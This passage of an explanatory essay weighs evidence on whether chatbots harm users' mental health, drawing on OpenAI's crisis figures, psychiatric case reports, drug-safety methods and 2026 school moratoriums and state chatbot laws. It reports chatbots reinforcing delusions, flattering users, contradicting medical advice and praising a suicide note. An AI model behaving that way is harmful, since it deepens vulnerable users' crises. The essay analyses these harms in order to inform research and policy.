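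Some of the people counted were probably not in crisis. OpenAI says that its system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that 200 users in a million are psychotic or manic, and that the system catches 180 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of everyone else, that adds about 500 people. The total is about 680, close to the published 0.07 per cent, but nearly three-quarters of the people flagged would be neither psychotic nor manic. The published figure could also be too low, since the system can't flag people who never reveal their distress to ChatGPT.

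Even an accurate count wouldn't show what ChatGPT did to these people. WHO says there may be more than 20 suicide attempts for every death, which for a billion people would mean about 34,000 attempts a week. That is far fewer than 1.5 million, but the difference doesn't show that ChatGPT drives people to plan suicide, because many more people think about suicide than attempt it. To judge whether 0.15 per cent is high, we would need to know what percentage of similar people who don't use ChatGPT say such things to anyone in a week.

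People may also seek out a chatbot because they are in distress, which would be a case of confounding. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of patients on antidepressants, who may have more suicidal thoughts than other people simply because doctors prescribe the drugs to people who are severely depressed.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) provides another count, from a search of the notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The search found 28 patients, or 0.013 per cent, whose use of a chatbot seemed to have made a psychosis worse. For 17 of the 28, it was their first psychotic episode.

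Bergson and colleagues say that their figure converges with OpenAI's 0.07 per cent, but the two measure different things, and neither is a rate of psychosis caused by chatbots. Theirs is the share of psychiatric patients whose doctors recorded psychosis-worsening chatbot use at any time in more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of all users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in one week, whatever the reason. The hospital figure is probably too low, because a doctor who doesn't ask about chatbot use won't record it.

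### What would show that a chatbot contributed

A count of crises doesn't show which people chatbots harmed and which would have fallen ill anyway. Other evidence can help, and the most distinctive is the chat record, which is often still available after a user has a crisis. A doctor can read it to see whether the user or the chatbot first brought up a delusion or a plan, and whether the chatbot then encouraged it or told the user to get help.

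*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London emergency department with delusions of grandeur, hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had found thousands of messages to a chatbot, starting three months earlier. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested she had supernatural powers. The order of events and the match between the replies and her delusions are some evidence that the chatbot contributed. But she had also had a cold and gone a week without sleep, and doctors investigated physical causes. An illness that was already developing might have prompted her questions.

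A chatbot can make an illness worse without having started it. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Shah and Morrin attribute the episode itself to drugs. Bergson and colleagues also found that the chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of their 28 patients, and they judged that it had set off new symptoms in only 3 previously healthy people. A claim that chatbots "cause psychosis" could refer to either group.

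Investigators need the whole record, not just the worst messages. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that the risk seldom appears at a single tipping point, because users drift toward a delusion or a crisis over days or weeks. In a lawsuit, the family's lawyers might quote the one reply that praised a suicide note and the company's lawyers the ten that gave a helpline number, but neither selection would show which replies the user acted on.

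Even a complete record can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. If she would otherwise have told one of them, ChatGPT may have deprived her of a chance to get help. If she would have told nobody, it may have made no difference or given her some comfort. Her family can't tell from the messages which is true, though a message urging her to keep her thoughts secret would be evidence for the first.

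Timing is mainly useful for ruling out a cause. A chatbot can't have caused delusions that began before the person used it. Symptoms that fade when the user stops and return when he starts again are much stronger evidence of a causal link. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* (Hammad, Afsar and colleagues, 2023), a guide for people who assess the safety of medicines, ranks the return of symptoms after restarting a drug among the strongest signs of such a link. Improvement after stopping is weaker evidence, because many illnesses come and go. With psychosis it may be very weak evidence, because doctors usually prescribe medication at about the time the family takes away the phone.

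Comparison rates work best when the harm is very rare. In the guide's example, about 30,000 patients had taken a drug, and five of them developed a dangerous blood disorder. The disorder affects about 4 people in 100,000, so about one case would have been expected. The chance of seeing five or more by coincidence was only 0.5 per cent. The assessors had started with 18 reports but confirmed only five. Counting all 18 would have made the disorder look more than 16 times as common as expected, instead of about five times. Suicide and psychosis are so much more common than this disorder that five cases among a billion users would be no evidence of harm. Researchers would instead have to compare rates among large groups of similar users and non-users.

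Model updates can also help show whether a chatbot causes harm, because millions of people get the new version at about the same time. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an update had cut the share of replies that fell short of its standards by an estimated 65 to 80 per cent in several kinds of sensitive conversation. If such replies had been causing many crises, crises should have been less common afterwards among ChatGPT users than among similar people using chatbots that hadn't changed.

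OpenAI published data on how the replies changed but not on what happened to the users. It tested the new version on difficult conversations it had selected, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI also warns that its future estimates of users in crisis may not be comparable with earlier ones, because its methods will change. A fall from 0.15 to 0.10 per cent might then mean only that the new method counted fewer false alarms. OpenAI could avoid this problem by applying one method to both periods, or by giving an update to a random half of users first and comparing the two halves.

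Without such a comparison, a rise in cases after a new model's release can be misleading. Bergson and colleagues note that 24 of their 28 cases came after the release in May 2024 of GPT-4o, a model known for flattery, though they say their study can't establish causation. About 57 per cent of the period they searched came after the release, so we would expect about 16 of the 28 cases to fall there even if the rate had never changed. More people were also using chatbots by then, and more doctors had heard of "AI psychosis" and might have asked about it. These changes could easily account for the other eight cases.

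### How drug regulators treat case reports

Regulators of medicines often act on case reports without waiting for proof. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that the evidence behind 72 per cent of the withdrawals was anecdotal. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* looked at 95 products withdrawn because of deaths. Regulators or companies had randomised comparisons in only eight cases, and the paper suggests that regulators acted as a precaution in many of the others.

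People who want quick action on chatbots can fairly cite these withdrawals to show that regulators needn't wait for a trial. But we can't use the withdrawals to estimate how often case reports turn out to be right, because the lists leave out drugs that drew alarming reports and stayed on sale. Some of the withdrawn drugs may also not have caused the reported harm, and few researchers study a drug after its withdrawal.

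Some patients taking GLP-1 weight-loss drugs reported suicidal thoughts, and their reports led to better studies. The labels of some of the drugs carried a warning. In 2024 the FDA had found no evidence that the drugs were responsible but couldn't rule out a small risk. It then analysed 91 trials with 107,910 patients, and Deccan Herald's *US FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight loss drugs* (2026) reports that patients on the drugs had no more suicidal thoughts or behaviour than those on a placebo. In January the FDA (2026) asked companies to remove the warning. Each report may still have been true, because some people who take a popular drug will become suicidal for reasons unrelated to it.

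Drug assessors also allow for publicity. The guide by Hammad and colleagues warns that news coverage and lawsuits can lead people to report a harm more often, so one drug may look worse than others of the same type only because it is better known. ChatGPT is the most famous chatbot, and several states are suing its maker, so a rise in reports about it this winter would be hard to interpret because publicity alone could cause it.

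The guide advises against adding up a numerical score for all the evidence, because different kinds of evidence don't combine that simply. The same caution applies to individual deaths in the first calculation above. If we multiplied the prior by a likelihood ratio of 3 for every tragic story, harm would soon look certain, even though there would be such stories among a billion people anyway. The ratio for one more story is close to 1 unless the story includes something we would rarely see if chatbots were harmless, such as a record of the chatbot introducing a suicide plan to someone who had never mentioned one. That record could be strong evidence that a chatbot can do this, but it wouldn't show how often it happens.

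For GLP-1 drugs, regulators could also draw on health records. The Medical Letter describes a study of 2,243,138 people who had just started either a GLP-1 drug or another type of diabetes drug. Those on GLP-1 drugs were no more likely to harm themselves. Because both groups were starting a diabetes drug, they were more alike than patients and the general public would have been. Researchers could similarly compare people who begin using one chatbot with people of the same age and medical history who begin using another, if the companies and health services let them link the records. They would learn whether one chatbot is more dangerous than the other, but they would not detect a harm that both cause equally.

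## How to decide before the research is finished

Linking chatbot records to health records could take years, and legislators and school boards are making decisions now. People often confuse the question of how likely a product is to do harm with the question of what to do about it. The likelihood depends only on the evidence, but the decision also depends on how bad the harm would be and on the remedy's drawbacks. Two people who agree that the probability of harm is 20 per cent can therefore still disagree about a ban.

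### A threshold for acting

Suppose a measure costs *C* whether or not the harm is real, and averts a loss *L* if it is. If the probability of harm is *p*, the measure averts a loss of *pL* on average. It is worth taking when *pL* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

Suppose *L* is 100, measured in the same units as the cost of acting. A warning that costs 1 is then justified if the probability of harm is above 1 per cent, and a ban that costs 40 is justified if it is above 40 per cent. After one modest study, the critic in the previous section put the probability at 45 per cent and the defender put it at 26 per cent. Both should therefore support the warning, but they still disagree about the ban.

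Both thresholds assume that the measure averts the whole loss, which a warning is unlikely to do. If the warning averts only 20, its threshold rises to 5 per cent. A measure can also pass its threshold without being the best one available. At the critic's 45 per cent, the ban averts 45 on average and costs 40, a gain of 5. The weaker warning averts 9 on average and costs 1, a gain of 8. The ban costs 39 more than the warning and can avert 80 more of the loss, so it is the better choice only when the probability exceeds 39/80, or about 49 per cent.

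When weighing a restriction, we have to count the benefits that users would lose. A ban on companion apps would take away whatever comfort they give, and some teenagers would move to apps with fewer safeguards. We also have to use the same harm when estimating probability and severity. It is easy to make the mistake of multiplying the probability that an app makes some teenagers dependent by the damage that cigarettes do, which would justify almost any restriction.

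### When it pays to wait

Suppose the ban's cost of 40 and the loss of 100 are spread evenly over ten years, the probability of harm is 45 per cent, and a one-year study will settle the question.

| Decision | Average gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Ban now and never review it | 5 |
| Wait for the study, then ban only if the harm is real | 24.3 |
| Ban during the study, then lift the ban if there is no harm | 24.8 |

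Waiting gains so much because there is a 55 per cent chance that the study will spare people nine years of a pointless ban. The temporary ban does slightly better, but only if the study can go ahead during it. If the ban leaves no users to study, it is no better than a permanent one. At a probability of 30 per cent, waiting without a ban is better than a temporary ban, by 16.2 to 15.2.

Real studies seldom settle a question, so these gains are overestimates. Delay also has no such value unless someone is running the study. A legislature that waits for "more research" without funding any accepts the drawbacks of delay without getting the benefit.

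Harms, like laws, vary in how easily they can be reversed. A student can usually make up for a year without an AI tutor, but a suicide is permanent. This difference is a reason to act against severe harms at a lower probability, provided the measure would prevent some of them.

### The precautionary principle

The best-known version of the precautionary principle, from the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This is consistent with the threshold, which doesn't require certainty either.

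A stronger version makes the seller prove that a product is safe. *Informing Policy Responses to Digital Technology Use and Youth Mental Health*, a review of more than 200 articles, reports that a former US Surgeon General called for this approach to social media. The idea appeals to people who remember how long tobacco companies exploited doubt. But no one can prove that a product is completely safe, because even a large trial with no severe events can't rule out a rare harm. A workable rule would have to specify the harm and the highest rate regulators will tolerate.

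The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including regulation, because regulations carry risks too. A ban on chatbots might remove the only thing that some suicidal people confide in. Defenders of precaution can reply that companies have money and lawyers to argue against acting, while future victims have neither. That is a good reason to distrust an industry's estimate of *C*, but *C* still has to be counted.

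The review cites as precedents the bans on lead and bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in some plastics, in children's products. Several countries introduced these bans before the evidence was conclusive. Parents lost little when BPA was banned from baby bottles, because they could buy other bottles. Users would lose far more from a ban on a general chatbot. The review concludes that there is "sufficient evidence to act now", although it finds that the research can't support robust causal claims and warns against blanket bans on smartphones or social media. These positions are consistent if "act" means taking measures that need less evidence to justify them.

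### Who decides how much evidence is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid such judgments. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

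Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and leave the decision to others, which is the separation this section began with. The philosopher Heather Douglas showed in 2000 why this separation is never complete. Pathologists examining the same rat liver slides from a dioxin study disagreed about how many showed tumours. When a slide was borderline, they had to choose which mistake to risk before anyone could calculate a probability. A researcher studying a companion app faces a similar choice if a participant stops answering questionnaires after a month, because she must decide whether to record a possible breakdown. She can reduce the problem by publishing the results with and without the breakdown counted.

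Douglas argues that values can affect how much proof we demand, but can't make a claim more likely to be true. Horror at a teenager's suicide is a reason to act on a lower probability that chatbots contribute to suicides, but it doesn't change that probability.

### Three official reports on social media

Between 2023 and 2024, three respected American bodies published reports on social media and adolescents and gave different advice.

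| Body | Length | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| American Psychological Association | Two reports, 6 and 11 pages | Social media is not inherently good or bad for young people, and companies should change particular features |
| National Academies | 287 pages | The research does not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level |
| Surgeon General's office | 25 pages | The research is not enough to conclude that social media is sufficiently safe, and governments should limit access |

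In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, a chapter of the *World Happiness Report*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) tried to explain the difference. They found that the reports drew on similar kinds of research. Only 59 of the 355 cited articles mainly about social media (16.6 per cent) used methods that could plausibly support a causal claim, and this share didn't differ significantly between the reports.

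Only 4 of the 617 articles cited appeared in all three reports. That figure overstates the disagreement, because the Surgeon General's office cited only 64 journal articles, while the National Academies cited 527. Even if both other reports had cited all 64, these would have made up only about 12 per cent of the total.

Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski attribute much of the divergence to how carefully each body handled its evidence. They rate the National Academies highest for admitting limits and contrary findings. The American Psychological Association supported a claim about infinite scroll by citing a study of self-control in Mexican-American teenagers, which drew no conclusions about social media. That citation is an error regardless of who reviews it, but other readers might rank the reports differently. Przybylski has long argued that screens have small effects on teenagers, and one person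 made most of the judgments about how the reports used their sources.

Two of the bodies also answered different questions. The National Academies asked whether the research shows that social media causes harm, and the Surgeon General's office asked whether it shows that social media is safe. "No" is a reasonable answer to both questions. They could have agreed about every study and still given opposite advice, because they put the burden of proof on different sides. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski didn't examine how the bodies turned evidence into recommendations, so their chapter doesn't show whose advice was better.

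*Two common practices that minimize evidence of risks* argues that researchers who report only correlations can obscure a risk concentrated among heavy users. Suppose one teenager in ten is a heavy user, and 20 per cent of heavy users are depressed compared with 10 per cent of the others. The correlation is only about 0.10, which many psychologists would call small, yet heavy users are twice as likely to be depressed. An official report on chatbots should give both the correlation and the relative risk, and say whether it is looking for proof of harm or proof of safety.

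### Minimum viable evidence

Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, propose changing how much evidence people need before they start looking for remedies. Amy Orben, who wrote the history of technology panics, and Nathan Matias of Cornell University describe a cycle that feeds itself. The University of Cambridge summarises it in these steps:

1. Companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to independent scientists.
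2. The scientists lack money and data, so they can't produce good causal evidence in time.
3. Without that evidence, governments struggle to regulate.
4. Companies that escape regulation have even less reason to pay for safety research.

Researchers usually have to show that a technology does harm before they can test ways of making it safer. Orben and Matias want researchers to do both at once. Under "minimum viable evidence", a panel would decide how much evidence is needed to start testing a remedy. The panel might consist of affected people, members of the public or a "science court" of experts. It would require less evidence if a company obstructed independent research or kept its own safety tests secret.

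The proposal sets a standard for testing a remedy, not for banning a product. The experiment suggested earlier, in which some users get an app that ends conversations after an hour, would cost little, so under the threshold above, even a low probability that the product is harmful would justify running it.

It makes sense for a panel to require less evidence before it starts testing a secretive company's product, because the company's silence provides little reassurance and the lower standard gives it a reason to cooperate. But a small developer may publish no safety tests because it can't afford any, so the panel should not treat a product as more dangerous just because its tests are missing.

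Orben and Matias also want public registries where people can report harms, as they report polluted rivers. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes a related list of possible harms, which would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in. Although the name makes clear that the harms are unproven, newspapers might still report an entry as a finding. A famous chatbot would also attract more entries than an obscure one. Researchers can use a registry to decide what to study, but they can't calculate a rate of harm from it.

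A remedy could also pass its test without helping anyone. An hourly reminder might cut the time people spend on a companion app without improving their sleep or making them less lonely, so researchers would have to measure those outcomes too. Panels could be stacked with people who have already made up their minds, so it matters who appoints them.

Other researchers put more emphasis on better studies. *From social media to artificial intelligence* argues that research on AI and children should first address the problems that led to "the misunderstanding of social media harms". Researchers can improve their methods and also test earlier, as long as they don't use the need for better methods as a reason not to test at all.

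### Which tobacco measures suit AI products

Each tobacco measure works for its own reasons, so we can check the policy comparison one measure at a time.

| Measure | Why it suits cigarettes | Do AI products share this? |
|---|---|---|
| Health warnings | All cigarettes carry the same well-established risks | No, the risks vary with use and remain uncertain |
| Age limits | Most smokers start young, and a shopkeeper can check a buyer's age | Partly, since young users may be more vulnerable, but age is harder to check online |
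| Taxes | The damage rises with the number smoked, and higher prices reduce smoking | No, hours of use are a poor measure of harm, and many chatbots are free |
| Advertising bans | Advertisements attract new smokers and tempt people who have quit | Partly, since notifications can draw users back |
| Disclosure | Companies knew things about their products that the public didn't | Yes |

Of the policies used on tobacco, a tax fits AI products worst, because it would charge a programmer for ten hours of debugging and a teenager almost nothing for twenty minutes spent discussing suicide. A health warning is inexpensive, but regulators could truthfully write little more on it today than that some users have come to harm and nobody knows how many. Instead of restricting advertisements, a regulator could restrict the messages an app sends to people who are trying to leave, such as Character.AI's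 plea to users deleting their accounts.

Disclosure fits best, because it is useful whether or not AI products turn out to be harmful.

Health authorities can count any fall in smoking as a success, but a fall in chatbot use is a success only if the people who stopped are better off. Regulators who borrow a measure from tobacco control need to check whether they are.

### The school bans in New York and Los Angeles

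On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI use by students up to eighth grade. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), the moratorium affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the total. Companion chatbots are banned in every grade. Up to 50,000 high school students can take part in trials of five approved tools. The policy makes exceptions for students with disabilities, students learning English and some career courses.

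Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on the same day, covering about 378,000 students (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). The moratorium applies to the district's own devices, where software now blocks generative AI (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). Both districts had already blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, and New York was ready to "embrace" it by May 2023.

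Jabari Brisport, a New York state senator, supported the new policy by saying that "we took too long to respond" to social media and smartphones. But the main danger in a classroom is that students let AI do their thinking, and we can't learn much about that from tobacco or Instagram. A better argument for the bans is that schools lose fairly little. The bans last a year, schools can teach without chatbots, and the few good studies of AI and learning found no consistent benefit. Even a fairly low probability of harm is therefore enough to justify them.

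Restrictions can still have unintended harmful effects. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski quote the National Academies on an experiment that banned laptops from university classrooms. The ban showed no benefit and may have harmed learning, because students in the group without laptops stayed away from class.

The year will be worth more if the districts learn from it. New York has set up a coalition of parents, teachers, students and experts to assess the moratorium and publish recommendations. Campaigners who support the policy complain that it lacks metrics for evaluating the tools. The city could get good evidence by randomly choosing half of the high school classes that want a tool to start a term later. All the students would then take the same test without AI. With about 2,000 classes of 25, and a fifth of the variation in scores lying between classes, the city would have an 80 per cent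 chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. A trial of a single tool in 400 classes would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.13. Some of the tools are limited to 15 or 20 minutes a week, so their effects could be smaller than that. The results would also apply only to approved classroom tools, not to students' use of ChatGPT at home.

Los Angeles blocked every student's device at once, so it has no comparison group within the district. It could use several years of earlier results to compare its students' progress with progress in similar districts without a ban. Both cities also need anonymous surveys of AI use at home, because students can still use ChatGPT and other chatbots on their own devices, as Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*. If home use rises as much as school use falls, we could not tell from unchanged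 test scores whether chatbots affect learning, since students would be using them as much as before.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Twelve US states passed laws on companion chatbots in 2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*. All twelve require apps to remind users that they are talking to an AI, every three hours in some states and every hour for minors in others. Unlike cigarette warnings, these reminders describe the product without claiming that it is harmful, so lawmakers need almost no evidence of harm to justify them. We don't know whether the reminders help, and they might upset some lonely users.

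New York State went further in October with a law that bars 12 categories of unsafe features for minors, including chatbots that pretend to be human, encourage self-harm or hold lewd conversations (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Children lose nothing of value when a chatbot stops encouraging self-harm, so that part of the law would be justified even if the probability of harm were very low. Checking ages is a larger burden, and it also affects adults. California's Adam's Law, signed in September, has the same difficulty, because companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

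Starting in 2027, California will also require companies to file annual reports on crisis referrals and their procedures for dealing with suicide and self-harm, according to JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. A count of referrals will be hard to interpret alone, because it rises both when more users are in crisis and when the software gets better at detecting them. The reports would be much more useful if they gave the number of users by age group, the share who spend several hours a day on the app, and how often the software missed a crisis in a sample of conversations.

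Companies could test the reminders by showing them every hour to a random half of adult users and every three hours to the rest, then asking both groups about sleep, loneliness and time with friends. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the state's new laws include limits on chatbot sessions for children. The state should find out whether children go to bed when a session ends or open another app.

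New York's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does a Washington law that requires protections for minors and reminders that a chatbot is an AI (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Researchers could survey teenagers in both states and in similar states without such laws, once this month and again next winter. The comparison would fail if companies made the same changes nationwide, so researchers should also ask which apps teenagers use and record what those apps do in each state. New York requires companies to delete age data after verifying a user's age. This protects privacy, but it may make company records useless for checking whether the law helped 13-year-olds more than 17-year-olds. A survey could collect teenagers' ages with their consent and their parents', but it has to start before January to record what teenagers did without the law.
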